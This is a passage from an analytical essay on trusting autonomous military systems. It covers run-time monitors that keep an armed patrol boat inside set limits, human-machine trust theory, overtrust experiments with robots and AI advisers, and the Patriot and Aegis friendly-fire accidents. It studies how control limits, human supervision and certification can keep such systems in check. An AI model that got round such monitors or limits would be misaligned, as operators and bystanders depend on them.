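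No formula of this kind exists for a good tactic or a lawful target. A monitor needs a quantity it can measure now and a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable values. Whether a left turn was wise depends on what the opponent does next, and neither a monitor nor a network verifier has a formula for recognising a warship.

Commanders can still limit such choices. They could allow an armed patrol boat to fire only inside a marked area, during certain hours, and after an officer has approved the target, and a monitor can enforce all of these rules. But the patrol boat could follow every rule and still sink a fishing boat if it misclassified the vessel and the officer approved the target based on that mistake. The limits reduce the places and times where a bad choice can do harm, but they don't make any particular choice more likely to be right.

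Tactics therefore need statistical evidence, such as the kill rates that Shield AI's agents had to reach. Those rates measure the agents' performance only against the opponents in the simulator. A real enemy can watch how the aircraft fights and adapt, so even a published win rate against American test pilots would be at best a rough guide to its performance in combat.

### Adaptive controllers in flight

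Flight trials have produced much less evidence about adaptability than about safety limits. The X-62A programme adapted quickly, but it relied on engineers to load revised agents from laptops beside the aircraft and sometimes after takeoff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An adaptive controller, by contrast, changes its own settings during the flight.

Engineers have tested adaptive controllers in flight since the early days of electronic flight control. The third X-15, an American rocket plane, had a controller that adjusted its own gain (how strongly it reacts to an error), keeping it as high as possible without making the aircraft oscillate. Pilots landed the aircraft safely 64 times. On 15 November 1967 it went into a spin at high altitude. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the controller then began to oscillate and prevented him from pulling out of the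 dive that followed. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. By the formula for failure-free trials, 64 safe flights would have supported only a claim that the chance of losing the aircraft on any one flight was below about 5 per cent.

In the 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 whose neural network adjusted the controls in flight. Engineers simulated failures, such as a jammed tail surface, and the pilot could turn the adaptive software off. This is a sensible way to test adaptation because it shows whether the software helps with a given failure and what happens if it makes things worse. Its limitation, shared by every adaptability test, is that the engineers chose the failures beforehand.

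Run-time assurance preserves some of the evidence about a system when the system learns. If the patrol boat's planner changes overnight, its earlier success rate becomes weak evidence of how it will perform, but the proof that the monitor will stop the boat before the boundary still holds. A navy could therefore let the planner learn within fixed limits and keep its evidence that the boat will stay within them.

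This works as long as the boat stays the same. A fouled propeller that reduces braking from 0.5 to 0.4 m/s² is a reason for the planner to adapt, but it also makes the monitor's 150-metre distance too short. The monitor could measure the boat's braking during the patrol and lengthen the distance to match. It would then be an adaptive program too, and engineers would have to verify how it responds to a false measurement.

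## Whether trust between people is a model for trust in machines

A monitor can keep the patrol boat inside its boundary, but it can't check whether the boat is following the right vessel. Armed forces already depend on judgement that nobody can fully check. A captain may send a lieutenant to board a suspicious trawler without having seen her board one before, and usually has good reason to expect her to manage. If people could trust machines in the same way, a navy could send the boat into situations in which it had never been tested. Some writers on military AI start from this comparison. *Trusted Partners*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes human-machine teaming as basically "a relationship".

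### Predictable behaviour and known reasons

*How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, a talk by Roff and Danks on an argument they published in 2018, describes two kinds of trust that soldiers use. "Thin" trust rests on knowing what something will do. It suits equipment but works only in familiar conditions. "Thick" trust rests on knowing why someone acts, and it carries over to new situations. A soldier who knows that a comrade would never abandon a wounded friend can predict what the comrade will do in a village neither has seen.

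Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle, but they need thick trust in each other because battle changes quickly and no training programme can cover every situation. Roff and Danks argue that neither kind of trust suits an autonomous weapon, by which they mean a machine that attacks targets without an operator, responds to changes in its surroundings and makes its own plans. Such a machine may do something new even in familiar conditions, which undermines thin trust. It also lacks the human beliefs, desires and reasons that soldiers could use to predict its actions, which rules out thick trust. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for machines of the near future, more autonomy means less trust.

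In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of someone who orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces but doesn't know how it will move through the room or whom it will consider hostile.

How predictable a machine is depends on what one tries to predict. No one can predict the patrol boat's heading at noon tomorrow, but if its monitor and braking model are sound, it will be inside its boundary. Thin trust in that limit is reasonable however novel the planner's choices are. The argument applies fully only where the choice itself matters, as when an armed boat selects a target.

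The claim that machines lack reasons does not hold for all software. When a program has explicit beliefs and goals, an inspector can read them to see why it chose an action, but cannot inspect a lieutenant's reasons this way. The claim fits learned networks better, and Roff and Danks single out learning machines as an especially hard case.

Even a complete list of the boat's goals would not show whether it can recognise what is around it. A captain who knows that the lieutenant wants to avoid a collision also takes for granted that she will recognise a ship in rain, from behind or half sunk, because people share eyesight and years of ordinary experience. The boat could have exactly the goals its designers intended and still run into a capsized trawler because its software didn't recognise an upturned hull. Danks says in the Increment interview that engineers are good at building systems that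 are reliable in particular contexts, but not necessarily at building ones that can tell which context they are in or notice that it has changed.

"More autonomy, less trust" is a fair rule of thumb about evidence, because every extra choice a machine can make adds behaviour to test. But a boat that can decide to stop when its camera fails has more autonomy than one that must carry on, and it probably deserves more trust.

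### Handlers, shared training and procurement

Roff and Danks propose three remedies and suggest that armed forces may need all of them. One is a specialist handler, like the soldiers who work with military animals. The other members of a patrol don't have to understand a search dog, because they trust the handler, who does. Like machines, dogs don't have human reasons for what they do, yet an experienced handler can often predict how a dog will behave somewhere new. Thick trust may therefore not require a human mind, provided that the handler knows the animal's habits and drives well.

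A handler's knowledge of a dog takes time to build up and lasts because the dog changes slowly, but software can change overnight. Suppose the patrol boat makes ten patrols a month and has a fault that shows up on one patrol in 100. Over a year, its handler has about a 70 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. If engineers replace the vision network every month, the chance of seeing a fault of that kind before the next version arrives is about 10 per cent. A handler can also see when a dog is tired or confused, whereas a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence. And a dog usually works within sight of its handler, who can call it back, but the boat may be 100 kilometres away with its radio jammed.

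The boat's handler has one advantage over a dog handler. Every boat with the same software has the same tendencies, so handlers can pool their logs and learn from a whole fleet. This is a good reason to create the job, but the person doing it would be more like an expert on one software version than a dog handler.

The second remedy is for the whole unit to train with the machine, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Soldiers would learn, for example, that the boat slows near buoys. People who train together also learn about each other's character, which helps them predict what a comrade will do elsewhere, but training with the boat mostly teaches a crew how the boat performs in training. Weeks of smooth running could even do harm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of experiments on automated aids, which found that people wrongly followed or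 depended on an aid significantly more often if it was always highly accurate than if its accuracy varied. Trainers should therefore make the boat fail in front of its crew, by jamming its position signal or covering a camera, so that the crew learns what a failure looks like.

The third remedy is to change how armed forces develop and buy these machines, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses. Roff says in an interview with the Carnegie Council that even the best robot won't do what its designers intended if the organisation isn't culturally prepared for it and hasn't trained its operators. Danks wants developers to tell users in which contexts a system will work and in which it probably won't. This remedy is the most promising because it can change the machine as well as people's feelings about it. A navy could refuse to buy a planner whose choices nobody can inspect,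 or insist on notice of every update. But users can be told only what somebody knows, and the developer may not know where a learned component stops working.

*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) points out that the public and allied countries, as well as the armed forces, have to trust military robots. The public and allied countries will never train with the patrol boat or meet its handler, so they have to rely on evidence that others collect.

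### Reliance and control

Many philosophers would object to the word "trust" here, because they think people rely on machines and trust only each other. Someone can feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but when a rope breaks they have only misjudged the rope. The disagreement is partly about words. *How much trust is enough?*, a British guidance card on military ethics, uses a definition in which trust rests on "the intentions or behaviour of another". Sailors can trust a boat if behaviour is enough, but not if trust requires intentions. Thin trust is more or less what these philosophers call reliance.

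"Reliance" is still a safer word than "trust", because people rely on objects such as ropes without asking whether they have good intentions. But a navy that changes the word still has to work out how far it can rely on an autonomous boat in fog.

Lawyers and diplomats tend to ask instead whether people keep control. McFarland, in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, observes that engineers usually talk about trust, which involves accepting some uncertainty about what a system will do. The United Nations group that discusses autonomous weapons hardly mentions trust. A 2021 summary by its chair instead lists ways to limit a weapon, such as restricting how long it operates and how far it can move, setting how predictable it must be, and ensuring that a person can switch it off.

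McFarland doesn't reject trust. He describes two views from research on how organisations govern people. In the first, trust and control are substitutes, so a manager who trusts an employee less has to supervise more. In the second, trust and control reinforce each other. He suggests that the law should set limits without dictating how a system stays within them, and that designers should make sure operators never have to trust the system beyond those limits.

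Run-time assurance fits this proposal well, because the navy relies on the planner only inside the limits that the monitor enforces. But lawmakers would have to write those limits in terms that suit machines, a difficulty McFarland acknowledges. They can't do that for the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, so a commander would still have to rely on the software to make that distinction or leave it to a person.

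Commanders also tend to lose control of an autonomous weapon after launch, and can then only rely on it. Danks warns that an enemy will try to use any off switch the weapon has. He recommends that a person look at the system and its surroundings before deciding whether to launch it, knowing that it may be impossible to recall.

*Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), argues that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer an adequate answer, because AI is advancing rapidly and will have a part in so many command tasks. It defends a form of trust that consists of holding certain expectations about an AI's behaviour without attributing intentions or morals to it. It adds that better technology can't secure this trust by itself, and that military organisation, culture and leadership must also change. *Trusting machine intelligence*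 (Mayer, 2023) similarly calls for a level of trust appropriate to the context. These aims are reasonable, but they presuppose that someone has measured how trustworthy the machine is in each context.

### Licensing a machine like a pilot

A pilot's licence is a way to decide whom to trust with an aircraft, and the Department of Defense's test guidebook recommends a similar approach for autonomous systems. In what it calls task-based certification, testers check whether a system can carry out a whole mission task in realistic conditions, instead of verifying its requirements one at a time. An authority certifies the system for a few tasks, adds others as the system matures, and withholds certification for any task without enough evidence. A companion method, human performance standards, holds the machine to the benchmarks that human operators already have to meet.

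The guidebook describes several of its own weaknesses. Suitable human standards may not exist, and some existing standards require an expert's judgement, so examiners may disagree. Realistic scenarios take a lot of time and money to build. The tools for applying human standards were still in development in September 2025.

A deeper problem is that those standards, written for people, leave out whatever every candidate can already do, much as the specification of a crewed boat does. An exam for a ship's watchkeeper tests knowledge of the rules for giving way to other vessels, but not whether the candidate can recognise a ship painted an unusual colour.

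Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot and professor of robotics, proposes a stricter standard in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She wants to replace the usual demand for meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which has two layers. A senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Separately, manufacturers and armed forces have to prove that the weapon identifies targets and responds to unexpected events significantly better than people would in similar circumstances. She would also end American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

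Cummings bases her argument on how badly people decide under pressure. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. She considered the Tomahawk cruise missile already better than a pilot against fixed, well-mapped targets. She did not think weapons relying on learned vision could meet her standard for moving targets, then or in the near future.

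Performing better than humans is a sensible minimum, but an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose human crews misidentify 2 per cent of vessels of every type. The patrol boat identifies everything correctly except passenger ferries, which make up 2 per cent of traffic, and it mistakes half of those for warships. Its overall error rate is 1 per cent, half the crews' rate, but arming it would be a serious mistake. Certifiers would need to compare the boat with human crews separately for every type of vessel that matters.

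Cummings explains why certifying a system with a short exam wouldn't work, though she doesn't compare certification with a pilot's licence. Engineers do not know how to predict when a learned vision system will misidentify something. She shows one network's output for a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine, each in a normal pose and in unusual ones, such as lying on its side. Changing the pose was enough to cause mistakes.

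A short exam works for people because the skills it tests predict others it doesn't test. Suppose 90 per cent of candidates are competent and fail each task 1 per cent of the time, while the other 10 per cent are weak and fail each task 30 per cent of the time. An examiner sets 20 tasks and passes only the candidates who complete them all. About 82 per cent of the competent candidates pass, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the weak ones do, so about 1 in 9,000 of those who pass is weak.

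Suppose the candidates are now programs, and 10 per cent of them are brittle instead of weak. A brittle program fails 1 per cent of the tasks in their usual form but 30 per cent of slight variations, such as the same ship in evening light. If the exam uses the usual forms, brittle programs pass as often as sound ones, and 10 per cent of those that pass are still brittle. Without knowing how skills go together, examiners can conclude from 20 successes only that the failure rate on tasks like those in the exam is below about 14 per cent. They can include variations, but then they must again choose which conditions to test, and the exam is no longer short.

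Graded permissions remain useful because each one can match the existing evidence. A navy might first license the patrol boat for home waters in daylight, then for night patrols, and start again on a new coast. Service members seem to want roughly this. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that they generally doubted the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent. According to his article for the Modern War Institute, their trust was higher when the machines had nonlethal jobs, worked under human supervision and rarely misidentified targets. This is evidence about what would make troops willing to use a machine, and two of the three conditions also limit the damage it can do.

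Supervised probation is another part of human licensing that transfers well to machines, and in some ways it works better for them because they can pool their experience, which human trainees can't. Twenty boats with the same software could complete 300 two-day patrols in a month. If no patrol failed and the conditions were varied enough, that would support a failure rate below 1 in 100 patrols. But the boats also share their faults, so an enemy who finds a blind spot in the software can use it against the whole fleet, whereas a pilot's blind spot endangers one aircraft at a time. A software update also has to trigger a review of the licence, a provision that human licences don't need.

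Probation depends on a supervisor noticing mistakes. Fatal accidents involving Patriot missile crews in 2003 are one reason to doubt that people always notice them, and experiments show some of the circumstances in which they don't.

### Robots as authority figures

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had just performed badly. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. Each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, to a meeting room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. While the volunteer read an article and completed a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and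 set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot, now brightly lit, was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had come in through was in the other direction and had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it get lost minutes earlier. The researchers then tried other failures on 16 more volunteers. They told some that the robot had broken down, and for others the robot pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. So 11 of the 16 people in the extra trials still followed it.

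The researchers suggest that the robot had become an "authority figure", like a fire warden. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered: the volunteers may have felt no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Most of the volunteers were students. There was no human guide for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been quicker to abandon a person who had lost the way. A result of 13 out of 13 supports only the claim that at least about 79 per cent of such people would follow a robot they had seen fail, in that building and with that kind of smoke.

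Results vary widely with the setting. In a navigation task without a staged emergency, Robinette (2015) found a significant loss of trust after a single failure. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, mentions another simulated evacuation, in which only about 12 per cent of people followed the robot. Wagner, who worked on the 2016 experiment, warns that researchers can't assume laboratory results will predict behaviour in a real emergency. He also writes that people in danger tend to react to a robot without considering how well it performs.

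If that is right, people can give a single mistake too much weight when they are calm and too little when they are under pressure. A crew might stop using a good boat after one embarrassing error in harbour, then follow a machine's bad recommendation during an attack because the machine has an official role and they have no time to think. Treating a robot as a fire warden is most dangerous when it leads people to disregard evidence of the robot's faults. In the experiment, people questioned the robot only when it made an obvious error during the emergency itself, and some followed it even then.

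### Manners and apologies

Earlier studies cited in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) found that people tend to trust a robot more if it is polite, speaks, or has a human-like face. In a virtual experiment that Wagner describes, significantly more people followed a robot that led them all the way to an exit than followed a series of robots that stood still and pointed.

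Robots can also win back trust with words. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, a robot made a mistake and later asked people to follow it again. An apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust the robot could each restore trust if it came with the new request, but not if it came right after the mistake.

An apology from a person is usually evidence that they have recognised an error, regret it and will try not to repeat it. A recorded apology from the patrol boat would be evidence of none of this unless engineers had changed the software. Similarly, an officer's courtesy shows that she has at least paid attention to the person in front of her, which a courteous line of text from the boat does not show. Comparing the boat with a person makes reliance worse here, because the cue no longer accompanies the quality it normally indicates. A message that the boat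 has stopped using a faulty camera would be more informative, provided that it was true.

### Advisers with credentials

The largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024), compares human and machine advisers directly. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer.

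The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Extensive testing raised that rate by less than two percentage points. Participants followed the human more often than the AI when the advisers were well tested, but followed the AI more often when the advisers were still in testing.

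A fallible human is preferable to a half-tested algorithm, though Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may see it the other way round. A trainee analyst at least has ordinary eyesight and can say that a picture makes no sense, while a half-tested classifier may have no minimum level of competence.

The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge leads to over-reliance. But switching isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to take advice.

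Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured over-reliance in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
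| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Rounds in which they switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. Kahn and colleagues think military training and education about AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove this. Their analysis gives little support to the explanation about AI education, because knowledge of AI had no significant effect on these errors. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were all at one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before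 most people had used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice in 44 and 45 per cent of rounds. These figures probably overstate people's aversion to algorithms. The totals of 516 and 1,592 are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. A participant who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected its advice.

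Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the young public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets responded sensibly to the descriptions, but the study can't show whether operators can match their reliance to a machine's real accuracy. To test that, researchers would have to make the better-described adviser more accurate and let people see the results of its advice over many rounds.

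## What the record of fielded weapons shows

US Army crews in Iraq in 2003 had to decide how far to trust the Patriot, an air-defence system. They had been taught to trust it, although the Army's own tests had shown that the software sometimes mistook one kind of target for another. Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

### How the Patriot chooses targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station where two soldiers watch displays. Software classifies each object the radar tracks, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

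In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles in the early 1970s. Safeguard would have engaged targets at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when a wrong shot would have mattered little. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. Hawley calls its software "brittle", meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations badly.

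### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members. The battery's display had shown an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The system sent the aircraft an identification query and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), and fired within the rules for self-defence.

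Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers such queries automatically, in an encrypted mode (Mode 4) and an unencrypted one (Mode 1). The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

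The software treated the missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, but this was weak evidence because the equipment often failed. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. Engineers had based the software's other criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq, so the criteria were very broad, and a Tornado coming in to land met them.

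The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. So the system was unreliable in conditions that its criteria didn't suit, and it also failed on awareness of limits. A classification that might change within moments is doubtful, but the inquiry describes no signal that warned the crew of this. Engineers could have made the system display how long the track had met the criteria, or how narrowly.

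Accounts of the accident differ. Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the crew had less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is better supported because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty equipment, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), but the British board listed eight contributory factors, most of them on the Patriot's side.

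### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. AP reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*).

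This incident is harder to assign to a property. The public accounts don't establish how the Patriot's software had classified the jet, or whether the battery was about to fire. If Coyle is right, the pilot had a correct warning that a radar had locked on, but no reliable indication of whose radar it was.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the false report to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the first available launcher would then fire by itself. It fired, and the interceptor's seeker found no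 ballistic missile but picked up a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The danger arose when the system was in automatic mode, a launcher was at ready and a track was classified as a missile. A model checker would have immediately found this combination among the eight possible ones, but only if someone had specified that a launcher must not fire merely because an officer made it ready. The Army wanted the system to fire by itself in a real missile attack.

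Central Command instead found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each site's report made operators at the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. The published summary did not explain why the operators made this mistake.

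The batteries' agreement may have meant very little. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), Patriot radars that worked close together and followed the same aircraft could create false missile tracks. If two batteries agree for that reason, their agreement is not independent confirmation. The case also weakens the argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016) that human variation protects against mass failure because thousands of people will hardly ever make the same mistake in the same way. Here people in three places made the same mistake because they all relied on the same kind of software.

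The system may also have held data that would have exposed the error. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television report based partly on unnamed Army sources, describes a display that gave the false missile a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself. Operators could call up the target's speed, which would have distinguished an aircraft from a missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. At another battery about 100 miles to the south, the display began showing White's companion aircraft as a missile. That battery had orders to launch, but its officers had more time and waited to examine the flight data.

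The next day, Riggs's sources say, the first battery's radar displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. Its officers no longer trusted the system, so they held their fire. They were probably right to do so, but a crew that ignores fifteen alarms might well ignore a real missile too.

### Rare errors among many aircraft

Even very accurate software would have produced false alarms in Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would have been false. In an attack by 400 missiles, the same four errors would make up 1 per cent of the alarms. The Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, and its operators' training to trust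 the software, would suit heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for Iraq.

The Patriot reliably hit ballistic missiles. The board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. However, the system was not reliable enough at not firing at other objects, so any description of it as unreliable needs to specify the task.

No feasible test would have measured the second property. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about 1 in 20,000. To show beforehand that the rate was below that, testers would have had to fly about 60,000 sorties past Patriot batteries without a loss, amid the same mixture of radars, faulty identification equipment and missing codes that the crews met in Iraq.

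Hand-written rules like the Patriot's can fail in unfamiliar surroundings, as can the learned software that the Modern War Institute (2026) warns about. But investigators could at least read the Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad.

### What Hawley found

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's team to find out how the crews had developed what he called an "absolute trust in automation". The team found that a series of operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying targets. Developers had not fully corrected the fault, and the Army had not taught crews about it. Users still believed the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

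Training made matters worse. The Army's board of inquiry criticised its emphasis on "rote drills", and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley puts little of the blame on them, since they did what their training and commanders encouraged. *Not by Widgets Alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, describes the lack of surprises in the team's assessment as the most surprising thing about it.

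Hawley has a stake in this conclusion because he warned the Army against the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently criticised training that taught crews to trust the system. Hawley also concedes that specialists in human performance are much better at predicting what kinds of errors people will make than when or how often they will make them. His analysis is therefore good evidence that such an accident could be expected, but it doesn't provide a failure rate.

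The Army later improved the software and taught trainees to question its classifications. Hawley reports that simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of the new version. The test crews were badly trained, so the errors may have come from the software, the training or both. In 2017 he wrote that similar errors still occurred, especially when a test departed from its script.

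The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley supports better supervision but doubts that people can provide it reliably, because they are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for long periods. The general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Requiring a person to approve each launch would achieve little if that person can rely only on the software's classification.

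### Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655

The US Navy's Aegis system also tracks aircraft and can fire missiles automatically. Scharre's later book *Army of None* (2018) describes how Aegis crews write rules in advance for particular threats and choose how much each rule may do without a person. This gives them more ways to match the automation to the situation than the Patriot's automatic mode does, which Hawley describes as mostly all-or-nothing.

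On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which had entered Iranian waters during a confrontation with Iranian speedboats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending toward the ship, as an attacker might. The crew had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

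Investigators blamed human error, made worse by stress. But the display showed only the current altitude, not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the main contractor, RCA, told Ding that he had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of the rate of change.

Another possible explanation is that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. Ding treats this as plausible but unproven. If it is true, the system needed to warn the crew that it had changed the number.

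On either account, the software met a specification to report the correct altitude, and verification would have confirmed this. Validation failed because a crew under pressure needed to know at a glance whether a particular aircraft was climbing.

### Organisation or software?

Hawley attributes the Patriot accidents partly to organisational causes. Some organisations, such as those that run nuclear submarines and aircraft-carrier decks, use dangerous technology with few accidents because their people are experienced and constantly wary. He writes that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. The Army seems to have thought parts of the Navy's approach were worth copying, because in 2006 it tried out a Patriot command post similar to the one on Aegis ships.

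The battery that held its fire on the second F/A-18 is the best evidence for this view. It used the same type of system and received the same kind of false alarm, and its officers checked it. But the battery was farther from the front and had more time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better crew.

Ding argues that both this theory and its main rival start too late, after a weapon has entered service. The rival theory holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. Ding looks instead at how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors typically write it to a fixed specification, and the people who will operate it can comment only when it is too late to change the design. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly calls brittleness a problem for designers, not operators.

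A Patriot failure in 1991 supports Ding. A timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran, until a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it. Better discipline among the crew would not have revealed a limit that nobody had told them about. (A constant failure rate would also have been the wrong model, since the risk rose with every hour of operation.)

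His other cases are more mixed. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker and ten sailors died, after its captain switched the steering to a backup mode. He had grown used to this mode partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions, but it removed built-in safeguards and let several stations take control. The design was confusing, the training was poor and the crew was exhausted. Engineers planning a backup controller for an autonomous boat could learn from this accident that a simpler mode isn't necessarily safer.

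Ding's favourable case is an Air Force planning tool that helped organise the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. When it struggled with the number of flights, its developers consulted users and made several fixes within 12 hours. One 17-day operation with a planning tool is weak evidence about weapons. Frequent updates also have a drawback that he doesn't weigh, since each one makes earlier test results less informative.

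The claim that organisation explains more than software is therefore unproven. Comparing Patriot with Aegis can't settle it, because there are only a handful of accidents and no public count of how often each system faced a similar decision. The causes also depended on one another. The British board concluded that a working Mode 4 reply would have saved the Tornado, and that a delay in firing probably would have too. When removing any one of several causes would have prevented an accident, there is no good way to rank them. A navy buying a patrol boat would find a ranking less useful than knowing that a software fault became fatal when the system's users had not heard of the fault.

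### Drone boats and self-guiding drones

Evidence about newer machines comes mostly from journalists. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California and that another had hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed in the water. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, whose captain was rescued from the water. An unnamed person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software.

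This account comes from one anonymous source, not an investigation. If the source is right, the fault was in how the components interacted, and testing each one alone would miss it. The collision also shows that stopping is not always a safe fallback, because a stopped boat becomes an obstacle to the others.

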